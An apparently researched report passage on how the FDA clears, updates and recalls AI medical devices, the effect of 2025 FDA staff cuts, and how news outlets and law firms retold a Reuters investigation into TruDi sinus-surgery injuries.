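TruDi, Sonio Detect and Medtronic's alert filter all reached US patients through 510(k) clearance, as nearly all AI devices do. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, with tongue depressors in class I, powered wheelchairs in class II and implantable pacemakers in class III. Most class I products need no review. Class III devices normally need premarket approval, which requires a clinical trial. Most AI software is in class II, where laboratory tests and a written comparison are often enough, according to Dubin, Simon and colleagues' *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (2021). Between 2008 and 2017, the FDA cleared 28,246 devices through the 510(k) process and granted premarket approval to 310.

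### How the FDA compares an AI device with an older one

The company chooses the predicate, and the FDA reviewer then works through three questions:

1. Do both devices have the same intended use?
2. If their technology differs, does the difference raise different questions of safety or effectiveness?
3. If it does not, do the company's data show that the new device is at least as safe and effective?

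An AI device can pass this test even if its predicate doesn't use AI. Suppose an older program outlines the lungs on a CT scan using hand-written rules about brightness, and a new one uses a neural network. Both produce an outline for a doctor to check, so they have the same intended use, and the main safety question for both is whether the outline is accurate. The company can answer it by running the new program on a few hundred stored scans and comparing the results with experts' outlines.

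Such a test can miss differences in how two programs fail when their average accuracy is the same. The older program might be slightly wrong on every scan, while the network is nearly perfect on most scans and badly wrong for the few patients who differ from its training examples. A careful reviewer would ask for separate results by age, sex and make of scanner. The company's comparison may also leave out the feature that matters most. In the 2023 clearance of TruDi, the table comparing the new version with its predicate has rows for the operating system and the mouse but none for segmentation, according to the copy on Innolitics.

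If no suitable predicate exists, a company with a low- or moderate-risk device can use the De Novo process, which requires it to show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. Competitors can then use that device as a predicate. PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools* describes a June 2026 order that formally put one type of machine-learning software for measuring medical images in class II. The classification dates from February 2023, and later products of the same type need only a 510(k).

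*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* warns that gaps in evidence can pass down a chain of predicates. Small losses in accuracy could also add up. Suppose each new program's sensitivity, the share of tumours it detects, is 2 percentage points lower than its predicate's, a difference that looks like chance in a test of ordinary size. Over five generations, sensitivity would fall from 95% to 85% without any single comparison looking bad. The FDA can prevent this by setting a fixed minimum sensitivity for a type of device.

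### When the FDA wants clinical data

The FDA can ask for clinical data in a 510(k) if laboratory tests are not enough to compare the new device with its predicate. This may happen when the new device is for different patients, when its technology differs in an important way, or when the predicate has turned out to have a safety problem.

"Clinical data" for an AI device often just means old scans from patients whose diagnosis is already known. Ren and colleagues found a reported clinical performance study for 505 of 903 AI devices, none for 218, and missing information for the other 180. Few of the devices had a trial in which doctors used the product on patients and researchers recorded what happened to them. RSNA, a radiologists' society, told the FDA that such forward-looking trials remain relatively rare for AI devices.

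Stored scans can show whether a program like TruSeg outlines the carotid artery correctly, but finding out whether surgeons trust its alerts too much would require watching them use it.

### When an update needs a new submission

A company must submit a new 510(k) if it makes a major change to a device's intended use or any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. It can make smaller changes without asking the FDA, but it must document why no submission was necessary. The table applies this rule to an imaginary program that looks for strokes on CT scans.

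| Change | Likely route |
|---|---|
| Fix a crash without altering any results | Document it |
| Close a security hole | Document it |
| Retrain the model so that it finds more strokes | New 510(k) if the effect on performance is significant |
| Extend the program from adults to children | New 510(k) |
| Let the program start treatment instead of alerting a doctor | New submission, possibly not a 510(k) |

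The company makes this judgement itself. If it decides not to make a submission, it keeps its reasons in its own files, where an FDA inspector may later read them, and nothing appears in the public database.

Retraining is particularly hard to judge because it can change the program's answer on any scan. Suppose retraining raises the share of strokes found from 90% to 92% overall but lowers that share to 75% in a group that makes up a tenth of patients. A company that looked only at the overall figure could call the update safe.

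### How a predetermined change control plan works

A predetermined change control plan lets a company get permission for updates in advance. The plan describes the changes the company intends to make and how it will assess them, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without another submission. The FDA issued its first final guidance on such plans for AI software on 4 December 2024. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is from August of that year.

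A plan for the stroke program might allow the company to retrain it for a new make of scanner. The company would commit to testing each new version on 500 scans not used to develop the model, and to releasing it only if it found at least 92% of strokes overall and at least 88% in every patient group listed in the plan. Extending the program to detect brain tumours would fall outside the plan and require a new submission.

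The advantage is that the company commits to a pass mark before it knows the results. But it could defeat the purpose by testing many versions on the same scans. If a version that is too weak has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a company that tries 20 such versions has a 64% chance of at least one false pass. A good plan would therefore require fresh test scans or limit the number of attempts.

### What the recall study found

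Reuters supported its account of the pathway with *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), a research letter published in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025. In November 2024, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale matched the 950 devices then on the FDA's AI list with the agency's recall database. They used the FDA's public summaries to classify each device as having no clinical validation, validation on existing data, or a forward-looking trial.

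They linked 60 devices (6.3%) to 182 recalls. The next table gives the causes, as the manufacturers described them.

| Cause | Recalls | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement error | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazard | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 76,257 |

The two remaining recalls must belong to the letter's fifth category, changes made after the device went on sale. None of the categories separates AI errors from other faults. TruDi's recalls are probably not among the 182, since TruDi is missing from the later version of the list.

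Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) began within a year of clearance. In their letter, Lee and colleagues called this about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. They were comparing how early the recalls came, but Reuters reported the comparison as "about twice the recall rate", which a reader could easily take to mean that companies recall AI devices twice as often as others.

Companies have recalled 6.3% of AI devices, a smaller share than of 510(k) devices overall. Dubin and colleagues, whom the letter cites for its comparison, found that companies had recalled 10.7% of all 510(k) devices and 16.1% of those in radiology, the field with most of the AI products. A newer study, *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, reports 11.4% for 510(k) devices outside plastic surgery. The share for AI devices will probably rise, since many are new and have had less time to develop problems, but these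 figures don't show that companies recall them unusually often.

The doubling is hard to check because Dubin and colleagues plot the time to the first recall but do not state in their text what share of recalls came in the first year. This share also depends on how long researchers have followed the devices, and AI devices are new. If the risk of recall were the same every year, half of the recalls would fall in the first year for devices followed for two years, but only a tenth for devices followed for ten.

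Lee and colleagues also give a better measure in the letter, one that allows for this. They estimate that 96.6% of AI devices go a year without a recall, 93.5% go three years and 91.8% go five years. The risk of a first recall is therefore 3.4% in the first year, about 1.6% a year over the next two and 0.9% a year over the two after that. So recalls of AI devices do come early, though not necessarily earlier than recalls of other devices.

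The count of 182 may also overstate the number of separate faults. Lee and colleagues counted every pairing of a recall number with a device, so a single fault that affected several listed products could count more than once. Dubin and colleagues instead counted all recalls of a device on the same date as one.

### Does missing validation lead to recalls?

Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Among recalled devices, those without validation averaged 3.4 recalls, compared with 1.9 for those that companies had tested on existing data and 2.0 for those with a forward-looking trial. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure to launch quickly may be one reason.

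Another explanation is that many of these products are large machines. A CT scanner that uses AI to sharpen its images can get clearance on laboratory tests. It often comes from a large publicly traded company, and it can be recalled for a mechanical fault such as a loose bolt. The letter's analysis adjusts for medical specialty, year of clearance and type of company, but not for whether the product includes hardware.

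In data that Ren and colleagues published in June 2026, companies had recalled 12.1% of AI devices that included hardware but only 2.1% of those that were purely software. They had also recalled a smaller share of devices with a clinical study (2.6%) than of those without one (7.8%), but this gap shrank once Ren and colleagues took other characteristics into account. For a typical radiology device with hardware and no earlier safety reports, they estimate a 3.7% risk of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. The uncertainty around both estimates is far larger than the difference between them.

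The median time to recall in their sample was 458 days, and a quarter of the recalled devices were recalled within 263 days, which fits the finding that many recalls come early. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, published in April 2025, reports that only 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a published clinical study. Ren and colleagues used the same sample, so this is not independent support.

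Lee and colleagues acknowledge three limits to their study. They relied on public validation reports, so they may have missed evaluations that appear only in the FDA's files. They also could not count software updates that companies did not label as recalls, and they had little follow-up on devices from after 2022.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the FDA, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the letter's numbers. HHS did not identify any errors in them in the published passage. Tinglong Dai, the letter's senior researcher, argued in a press release quoted by Optometry Times (2025) that the FDA should either require proper human studies before clearance or issue approvals that expire unless evidence shows the product works.

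### Everhart's criticism and the case for the pathway

Alexander Everhart told Reuters that the FDA's traditional approach is "not up to the task" of ensuring that AI devices are safe and effective. He objected that companies can cite predicate devices that have no AI, and that the public depends on manufacturers to do a good job.

Defenders of the pathway can first cite its speed. AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* counts at least 255 radiology AI clearances in 2025, about one every working day. If each needed a trial, the FDA could not process nearly that many, and patients would wait longer for useful programs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that poorly designed rules could delay access and discourage investment.

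Trials can also miss rare injuries, and no plausible trial of TruDi would have settled whether its AI causes strokes. If one sinus operation in 10,000 leads to a stroke and a new program doubles that risk, a trial would need about 235,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. The two groups together would equal nearly two years of all US sinus operations.

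A test on stored scans would cost much less than a trial on patients and could still have given surgeons useful information. If a program outlines the carotid artery correctly on about 95% of scans, testing it on 300 stored scans would measure that rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. Everhart's criticism is therefore most convincing for products like TruDi, for which no such result is public, and less so for products like Sonio Detect, whose summary includes detailed error rates.

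The low recall rate for purely software devices gives some support to the argument that a small change to a proven product adds little risk. But a recall happens only after somebody notices a fault, and many AI errors are hard to notice. Recall rates are also a poor guide to whether trials work. Dubin and colleagues found that devices with premarket approval, which requires trials, had 2.7 times the recall risk of 510(k) devices, probably because devices that need premarket approval are more dangerous to begin with and regulators watch them more closely.

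The argument that monitoring after sale will catch what the review missed is weaker, and the FDA has declined to rely on it. In October 2025, a petitioner asked the agency to exempt some radiology AI from 510(k) review if the manufacturer already had a clearance for a similar product. In return, exempt manufacturers would have had to monitor their products in use. The petitioner called the US pathway burdensome and said it leads manufacturers to offer American hospitals fewer functions, according to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*.

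The FDA refused the exemption request on 1 April 2026. It cited variable performance, the danger of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. It also wrote that one clearance does not show that a manufacturer is competent to develop the next product. The refusal addresses part of Everhart's complaint by keeping a check that does not depend on trusting manufacturers, but he considers that check inadequate.

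HHS spokesman Andrew Nixon told Reuters that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product. This accurately describes the law, because the test of substantial equivalence is the same with or without AI, but it does not rebut Everhart's argument that the standard itself suits AI badly. Whether the FDA has enough experts to apply the standard well is a separate problem.

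### The FDA's guidance and proposals

The FDA has responded to AI mainly with guidance, which explains what the agency would like to see but does not bind companies. The table shows the status of the main documents in the latest available plans, which date from October 2026 unless the table gives another date.

| Subject | Status |
|---|---|
| Change control plans for AI software | Final since December 2024, with a new version in August 2025 |
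| Design, testing and monitoring of AI software over its lifetime | Draft since January 2025; the FDA aims to finalize it by the end of September 2027 |
| Submissions for surgical robots | Draft since September 2026; the FDA has made finalizing it a priority |
| Generative AI devices | Discussion paper from August 2026; draft guidance planned by the end of September 2027 |
| Choosing predicates, and using clinical data in 510(k)s | "Under construction" in the plan for fiscal 2026 |

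The lifetime guidance is the most relevant to a product like TruDi. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a 67-page draft that covers risks, data and user interface design. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the FDA wants developers to explain how a model works, test it on representative groups of patients, deal with bias early and watch for drift after the product goes on sale.

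*CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, an agenda from the FDA's device centre, listed the lifetime guidance among documents to publish if resources allowed. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it moved to the top list for fiscal 2027. If the FDA meets that target at the very end of the fiscal year, the draft will have taken almost three years to finalize.

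For generative AI, the FDA is considering an approach loosely modelled on how doctors are trained. A product would first undergo standard tests outside the clinic, and the company would then confirm its performance in clinical use. The evidence required could depend on how independently the product acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA had received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice by November 2026.

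Guidance alone cannot create a binding duty to monitor AI after sale. The FDA can require such monitoring for a particular type of class II device, and Congress could give it wider powers. A senator released a draft bill in October 2026 that would give the agency new authority over AI, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

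## The FDA's capacity to review AI devices after the 2025 staff cuts

Five current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the agency has become less able to review AI devices since early 2025, when the Trump administration began cutting its staff. Their account focuses on two small units in the FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health.

### What the two units did

The Division of Imaging, Diagnostics and Software Reliability tests algorithms and advises the officials who decide on applications. The FDA began hiring more AI specialists around 2022, mainly for medical imaging, and many of them joined this division, which had about 40 people by early 2025. One former employee told Reuters that some senior regulators "have no idea how these technologies work", so the scientists explained to them why a product seemed safe or unsafe. Recruiting these specialists was hard because many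 could earn more at private companies.

The Digital Health Center of Excellence, which had about 30 staff, wrote policy. The FDA finalized its guidance on planned updates to AI devices under Troy Tazbaz, the center's director for two years, according to MedTech Dive. Losing people from the center affects how well companies know what to test before they apply, while losing people from the first unit mainly affects how closely the FDA can examine a product.

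A former employee told Reuters that scientists in the testing division tried to "break" AI models. They tested the algorithms in a variety of clinical situations and checked whether performance got worse over time. The table uses invented examples, not actual FDA tests, to show how someone could do this with a program that outlines the carotid arteries on CT scans.

| What the tester changes | Example | Possible failure |
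|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Scans from a manufacturer missing from the training data | The outline is too wide on noisier images |
| Anatomy | Patients with a gap in the bone over the artery | The program puts the artery where the bone would normally be |
| Image quality | Streaks caused by metal dental fillings | Part of the artery has no outline |
| Tiny details | The same scan, rotated by 2 degrees | The two outlines differ by several millimetres |
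| Time | Scans taken after a hospital changes its settings | Accuracy drops although the program is the same |

The scientists also tried to reduce "hallucinations", in which a model generates false information. For example, a program that sharpens blurry scans might draw a smooth bone wall where the patient has a gap. The sharpened scan would look better than the original but be more dangerous for a surgeon to rely on. A reviewer who saw only the program's average score would probably not think to look for this error.

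### Who left in 2025

On the weekend of 15 February 2025, the administration fired at least 200 people from the device centre, according to BioCentury's *First round of cuts torpedos FDA morale, more firings expected* (2025). BioPharma Dive reported that Scott Whitaker, head of the device industry group AdvaMed, had heard the number was 230 to 240. The centre had 2,230 employees in 2023, so it lost roughly one in ten.

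The firings mostly affected probationary workers, who had typically been at the FDA for less than two years. That put AI specialists at particular risk, because the agency had hired many of them recently with fees paid by device companies, as Whitaker pointed out in RAPS (2025). The fees covered at least part of many of these salaries, so firing these people saved taxpayers less than the full amount of their pay.

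Reuters' sources said that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the testing division were laid off or chose to leave, and that the policy unit lost about a third of its staff. The FDA has not published figures for either unit, but other outlets also reported cuts to its AI staff. STAT's *AI staff cuts at FDA amid broader HHS terminations* (2025) reported that the cuts included people who reviewed AI products. RAPS identified one of them as Quentin Moore, who had worked on the imaging software team for almost three years and wrote about his firing on LinkedIn.

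The exact numbers are uncertain. Radiology Business' *Imaging industry lobbying group criticizes FDA staffing cuts* repeats STAT's early count, in which the cuts included 10 of the 40 people who reviewed imaging devices and 40 people on a team tied to AI research. If that team was the testing division, STAT's count of 40 conflicts with Reuters' 15. The two outlets may have counted different groups, or STAT may have counted before some staff were reinstated.

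The government began reversing some of the firings within a week. It rehired two of the three people it had fired from the digital health office, along with some reviewers of AI imaging software, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA works to reverse layoffs, rehire lost staff*. So if the policy unit lost about ten people, as Reuters' figures imply, most must have left after the February firings or by choice. Some fired staff had already arranged interviews with companies by the time the FDA asked them back, RAPS reported.

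A second round of cuts on 1 April removed about 200 more people from the device centre, but Citeline's *CDRH Staff Cuts Focus On Administrative Workers, Spare Reviewers* describes them as mainly administrative staff. HHS, the FDA's parent department, had said it would not cut device reviewers in that round.

The policy unit also kept losing its leaders. Tazbaz left in January 2025, before the firings. *Key digital and device leaders depart FDA* (Aguilar, 2025) reports that his successor, Sonja Fulmer, left that summer for the Mayo Clinic, and that the next acting head, Jessica Paulsen, was leaving by December.

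### More devices, fewer people

The FDA kept authorizing AI devices at a growing rate. The next table shows the pace, calculated from IntuitionLabs' running totals for the AI-enabled device list.

| Period | AI devices authorized | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 to 19 October 2023 | 461 | about 165 |
| 20 October 2023 to December 2025 | 626 | about 285 |
| January to 29 June 2026 | 181 | about 365 |

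The figures are rough because the FDA keeps adding older devices to the list. An authorization also reflects work that began months earlier. But the figures show no sign of a slowdown after the cuts.

Two former employees told Reuters that some device reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. This is plausible. If 25 people took over the work of 40, each would have 60% more to do. If the amount of work also grew by a fifth, each would have 92% more.

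The average increase across the device centre was probably smaller. MedTech Dive reports that the centre received 21,780 submissions of all kinds in 2025, 5% more than in 2024, and cites a ProPublica estimate that it had lost about 22% of its staff by August. On those figures, submissions per employee rose by about a third. Submissions per reviewer may have risen less, because many of those who left were not reviewers, though the remaining reviewers may have taken on some administrative work.

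Published measures of review speed look good. The centre said it was on track to meet its main review-time targets "despite resource challenges", and it authorized 124 novel devices in 2025, up from 120 in 2024. It did not publish separate review times for AI devices.

Meeting a deadline is weak evidence of a good review, since a rushed reviewer can meet it too. The main target for 510(k) submissions counts only the days the FDA has the application, not the time the company takes to answer the agency's questions. If an overworked reviewer sends a vague list of problems, it could take the company weeks to work out what to fix, and those weeks wouldn't count against this target. A separate target for average total time would capture some of the delay.

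Philip Desjardins, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter who represents device companies, told MedTech Dive that the FDA was sending his clients less detailed letters about what was wrong with their 510(k) applications. Jason Brooke, another lawyer for device companies, said the FDA had given a client feedback on how to analyse an AI product's performance, then changed its expectations a year later.

These lawyers have an interest in predictable reviews, and a review that frustrates a company may still protect patients. Son Nguyen of the law firm Cooley complained that new reviewers had taken over some applications midway and were more conservative than their predecessors. The new reviewers may have misunderstood the products, or they may have noticed risks that the first reviewers missed.

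Recall data would not quickly show whether reviews had become worse. Lee and colleagues estimated that 3.4% of AI devices are recalled in their first year, or about ten of the roughly 285 authorized each year before 2026. If weaker reviews raised that number to 15, the increase would be hard to distinguish from chance, because a year with 15 or more would occur about once in 12 years even if nothing had changed.

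HHS spokesman Andrew Nixon told Reuters that the FDA's standards were no different for AI devices. He also said the agency continues to recruit people with expertise in AI. A former reviewer who left in 2025 worried that with too few resources "things are more likely to be missed". Nixon's answer does not address this concern, because reviewers can apply the same standard but have less time to look for flaws.

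### Why the cuts do not explain the TruDi injuries

TruDi's AI features went on sale in 2021, and the later of the two operations behind the lawsuits took place in May 2023, 21 months before the first firings. Before it lost the staff, the FDA had also cleared Medtronic's alert filter and the version of Sonio Detect in use when the June 2025 complaint arrived.

A shortage of AI expertise could still have mattered in 2021, because the FDA did not greatly expand its AI staff until around 2022. The public record does not show whether Acclarent decided that the update needed no new submission. If it did, the FDA would have had no submission to review, even with many more AI scientists.

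The cuts could have affected how the FDA handled later complaints. According to MedTech Dive, device reviewers also help classify recalls and track adverse events. The complaint about Sonio Detect reached the agency four months after the first firings, as did some of the later TruDi reports that Reuters counted. A busy reviewer might take longer to notice that several reports describe the same fault. HHS did not answer Reuters' questions about Sonio Detect, and no public evidence shows that the FDA missed a pattern in the TruDi reports because of staffing.

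### Recalls and the shortage before the cuts

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found staffing problems at the FDA that began before 2025. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), published in December, found that the FDA oversaw recalls of 3,934 devices in the five fiscal years to September 2024 and could not meet its goal of terminating each recall within three months. The FDA terminates a recall when it decides that the company has made all reasonable efforts to fix or remove the product. FDA officials blamed a lack of resources. They have a reason to ask for more staff, but the missed goal supports their explanation.

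This may partly explain why the FDA still listed four TruDi recalls as open in 2026. But the agency's definition of an open recall implies that the companies still have products to correct or remove, and if they do, it cannot be the whole explanation.

The FDA tried to hire more recall staff in late 2024, but the new administration's hiring freeze stopped it, according to Word & Brown's *GAO Probe Finds Understaffed FDA Putting Some Medical Device Recall Work*. The agency had a workforce plan running to fiscal 2027, but officials told the GAO in early 2025 that they considered it obsolete. They had not reassessed how many people and what skills they needed to oversee recalls.

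Senator Dick Durbin, one of two senators who had asked for the investigation, said the report detailed "the harms caused by drastic staffing cuts", ProPublica reported. But the recall figures end before the cuts, so they can't show that the cuts caused harm. They are better evidence of a long-standing shortage, which the cuts and the hiring freeze probably made worse.

The FDA continued to take action against device companies in 2025. Its device centre issued 59 warning letters and 110 communications about recalls, more than in 2024. Some of the increase in recall communications may have come from the FDA's expansion that year of its early alerts about potentially high-risk recalls to all types of device.

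### Money, AI tools and hiring

A lack of money does not seem to have been the main obstacle to keeping reviewers. The current industry fee agreement allowed the device centre to collect nearly twice as much as the previous one, according to MedTech Dive. Congress also gave the FDA full-year funding for fiscal 2026 in the package that ended the government shutdown in November 2025. The accompanying Senate report directed the agency to report within 90 days on its authority to regulate AI devices.

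The FDA and the industry have since negotiated the next fee agreement, which would cover fiscal 2028 to 2032. It focuses on making reviews more consistent instead of faster, according to RAPS's *MDUFA VI deal promises to boost domestic priorities, review consistency*. That focus addresses the complaint about changing expectations more directly than a shorter deadline would. Congress still has to reauthorize the fees. In November 2026, a senior FDA official predicted that the midterm elections would not prevent reauthorization, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*.

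In 2025, Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, introduced internal AI tools to reduce the time scientists spend on reviews, according to *FDA's list of authorized AI-powered medical devices quietly grows* in Becker's Hospital Review. In September 2026, the agency announced a deputy commissioner for technology and AI.

Such tools could help a reviewer find the accuracy results for women over 70 in a long application, or notice that two tables are inconsistent. That would free time for harder questions. But if the company never tested its program on patients with gaps in the bone over the carotid artery, a tool that only reads the application cannot supply those results. Someone still has to realize the test is missing and ask for it, which is the kind of advice the testing division gave.

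Hiring started slowly. In early 2026, Nixon told MedTech Dive that the FDA was hiring more than 1,000 reviewers, inspectors and investigators, but on 25 March the federal jobs website listed only 13 FDA vacancies. One advertisement can cover many posts, so the two numbers do not necessarily conflict. By July, the agency had announced plans to fill 2,200 positions (Beasley, *Biotech experts want FDA drug reviews based on science, not politics*). In October, Michelle Tarver, who has directed the device centre throughout, described it as being on what RAPS's *Tarver* called a "recruiting tear". The FDA as a whole still had more than 1,000 open jobs on 12 November (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

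The agency's leadership is less stable. Makary resigned in May 2026, and President Trump's nominee to replace him, Heidi Overton, withdrew or lost the nomination in November. On 30 November, the health secretary announced that Sara Brenner would return as acting commissioner, according to RAPS's *Sara Brenner to return as acting FDA Commissioner*.

The hiring figures don't show how many AI specialists the device centre has regained, and HHS has declined to disclose the centre's total staff numbers. New reviewers take two to three years to train, according to Sean Boyd, a former head of one of the centre's offices. Someone who joined during the October 2026 recruiting drive would therefore be fully trained between late 2028 and late 2029.

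## How the press, lawyers and the medical field responded to the report

Other news sites began retelling the Reuters investigation the week it came out. Seven retellings, five from technology and general-interest sites and two from health and device publications, give a fair idea of how the coverage presented its findings. None of them added evidence about TruDi, so any differences from the original came from the rewriting.

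### The hallucinating robot

Gizmodo's *The Last ‘Person’ You Want Handling Your Surgery Is a Hallucinating Robot* strayed furthest from the Reuters report. The surgeon holds and moves the instruments and TruDi only shows where they are, so it is not a robot. Reuters mentioned hallucinations only as a general weakness of AI models that FDA scientists tried to reduce, never in connection with TruDi.

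Gizmodo also wrote that the FDA hadn't attributed the injuries to AI because the incidents were "still under review", which suggests that the FDA would eventually reach a finding. Reuters had given a different reason, that incident reports like these aren't intended to determine causes.

Gizmodo made the worst numerical error, which concerned recalls. Reuters had reported that 43% of recalls of AI devices came within a year of authorization, but Gizmodo wrote that 43% of the devices were taken off the market within a year. Lee and colleagues, who did the research, estimated that about 3.4% of AI devices are recalled in their first year, so Gizmodo's figure is more than 12 times their estimate. Many recalls also involve correcting a device where it is, without removing it from the market.

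### Reports that became incidents

Tom's Hardware reported in the headline of *Adding AI to sinus surgery system saw malfunctions rocket* that malfunctions rose "from eight to 100 incidents". One of the eight was an injury report, and the 100 were unconfirmed reports, some of which may describe the same event. The publication does caution in the second paragraph that the reports are incomplete and don't definitively show that AI was the root cause. But it also describes lawsuits over three AI devices, while both lawsuits in the Reuters article concern TruDi.

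De Boer wrote in *AI Enters the Operating Room*, a Gadget Review article, that the AI upgrade "triggered" a 1,250% increase in injury reports. The rise from eight reports to 100 is an increase of 1,150%, and most of those reports described no injury. Later in the article, De Boer wrote only that the upgrade "coincided with" a tenfold increase, which is about right.

Reuters counted 1,401 reports, which concerned dozens of devices from a list of 1,357. Ground News, a site that gathers coverage from many outlets, wrote that the reports "involve 1,357 AI devices", wrongly implying that every device on the list was the subject of at least one report.

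VICE's *AI-Powered Tools in the Operating Room Is Probably a Bad Idea* treated the whole FDA list as a "field of AI surgical devices", though about three-quarters of the devices on it are for radiology. It also placed Acclarent under both Integra and Johnson & Johnson, which sold the company to Integra in 2024.

Some outlets misstated the claims when they repeated them. 112.ua's *Patient Injuries Linked to AI System Failures in Healthcare*, which credits another website for the story, says that medical AI has injured "dozens of patients", but its own text gives a figure of at least ten. Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026) said that TruDi "began receiving feedback from the FDA" about malfunctions, when in fact the reports went to the FDA.

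### Which caveats survived

Two publications closer to medicine also retold the Reuters story. MedBound Times' *AI Enters Operating Rooms, Raising Alarms Over Surgical Errors and Patient Safety* attributed the count of ten injured patients to "regulators", which makes unverified reports sound official. It added an allegation, absent from the Reuters report, that nobody had warned the patients about the risks of AI guidance. The device trade magazine MD+DI published a more careful account, which Patsnap Synapse republished. Tangermann's *AI-Powered Surgery Tool Repeatedly Injuring Patients, Lawsuits Claim*, written for Futurism, also kept the main warnings despite its headline.

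The table shows how the seven handled three points that Reuters had made.

| Retelling | Were the later TruDi reports unconfirmed? | Was AI's role unclear? | Did a company deny the link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gizmodo | Says so only of the earlier reports | Says the FDA has yet to decide | Yes |
| Tom's Hardware | Calls them incomplete | Yes | Not mentioned |
| VICE | Not mentioned | Gives this only as the companies' argument | Yes |
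| Tangermann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| de Boer | Yes | Yes, despite "triggered" | Yes |
| MedBound Times | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Patsnap Synapse | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The seven preserved the basic warning about cause fairly well, but none mentioned that the FDA can receive several reports about one incident, or that Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' allegations. None told readers that the same surgeon had performed both operations, or that Acclarent had paid him more than $550,000. De Boer even referred to "surgeons" whom the AI allegedly misled. A reader would naturally assume that the two strokes involved different surgeons, which would be much stronger evidence against the device.

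Tangermann also wrote that TruDi uses AI to confirm the position of devices inside the patient's head. Reuters had described Dean using TruDi, "which uses AI, to confirm the position of his instruments", which is easy to misread as saying that the AI does the confirming. According to the public documents, TruDi uses magnetic tracking to locate instruments and machine learning to label the scan. This mistake is less obvious but matters more for the question of AI, because it makes every report of a misplaced instrument look like an AI failure.

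Some errors in the coverage came from Reuters. The MD+DI article misdated the Sonio Detect complaint to June 2022, copying the error from a highlighted quotation in the Reuters report. Several outlets also repeated the claim that AI devices are recalled at twice the usual rate, which came from Reuters's loose wording about how early the recalls happened.

### The criticism that Reuters spread "bad vibes"

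Paone (2026) criticized the Reuters investigation in the surgical trade press on 13 February, writing in *ICYMI* that negative stories about AI can become accepted truths among the public and that Reuters had "spread some more bad vibes" about it. The item is only a few sentences long, and Paone identifies no factual error in the Reuters article. Paone also describes the article as a report on errors "caused by faulty AI performance", but Reuters never established that AI caused them.

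The article's caveats answer part of the complaint. Reuters used the word "unconfirmed" next to the numbers in the second paragraph, and said in the fifth that AI's role in the events is unclear. It also reported the companies' denials and proponents' hopes that AI will find cures and improve surgeons' skill.

The caveats don't fix the article's central comparison. Reuters compared eight reports from before the AI was added with at least 100 from after, without saying that the number of TruDi operations was unknown or that use of the system had grown. It also didn't mention the recall of miscalibrated instruments that began six weeks after the AI launch, or the complaints about misplaced instruments on systems without AI. A reader could accept every caveat and still think that AI must explain the increase. These omissions are a better criticism of the article than "bad vibes", and one paragraph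 would have fixed them.

The headline also made the fetal ultrasound complaint sound like something that happened in an operating room. Most people who saw it on a phone presumably didn't read as far as the fifth paragraph.

### Law firms look for patients

Morgan & Morgan, which calls itself America's largest injury law firm, has several pages inviting TruDi patients to contact it. Its *Dealing With a Botched Sinus Surgery?*, which one of the firm's attorneys reviewed on 7 May 2026, lists possible complications including strokes, infection and loss of smell. The firm charges nothing unless it wins.

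These pages are poor sources on the device. Morgan & Morgan's *TruDi Navigation System Lawsuits* describes TruDi as a system for orthopedic and spine surgery that helps surgeons place screws and rods, and it lists implants pressing on the spinal cord among the alleged injuries. That description is wrong, and elsewhere the same page correctly calls TruDi a guide for ear, nose and throat surgery. Someone seems to have mixed up two products. Morgan & Morgan's *My Robotic Surgery Went Wrong. Could TruDi Navigation Be the Cause?* also wrongly links TruDi to robotic surgery.

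Another firm, Parker Waichman, cites Reuters throughout its *AI Medical Device Lawsuits* and seeks patients harmed by any AI device. It tells readers that the allegations are disputed and that a recall doesn't establish liability. But it credits Reuters with reporting that authorized AI devices number "in the thousands", when the figure was 1,357.

Morgan & Morgan refers to "emerging cases" and to patients across the country raising questions, but doesn't identify any cases. No further TruDi lawsuit appears to have been reported by early December 2026, though a suit in a county court can easily go unnoticed, and lawyers may still be collecting records.

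Time limits may partly explain the lack of new suits. Texas usually allows two years to sue, so a patient injured there before February 2024 would have been too late by the time Reuters published, unless an exception applied. Other states have different deadlines. The lack of new suits is therefore a poor guide to how many people TruDi may have injured.

### How publicity can raise the number of reports

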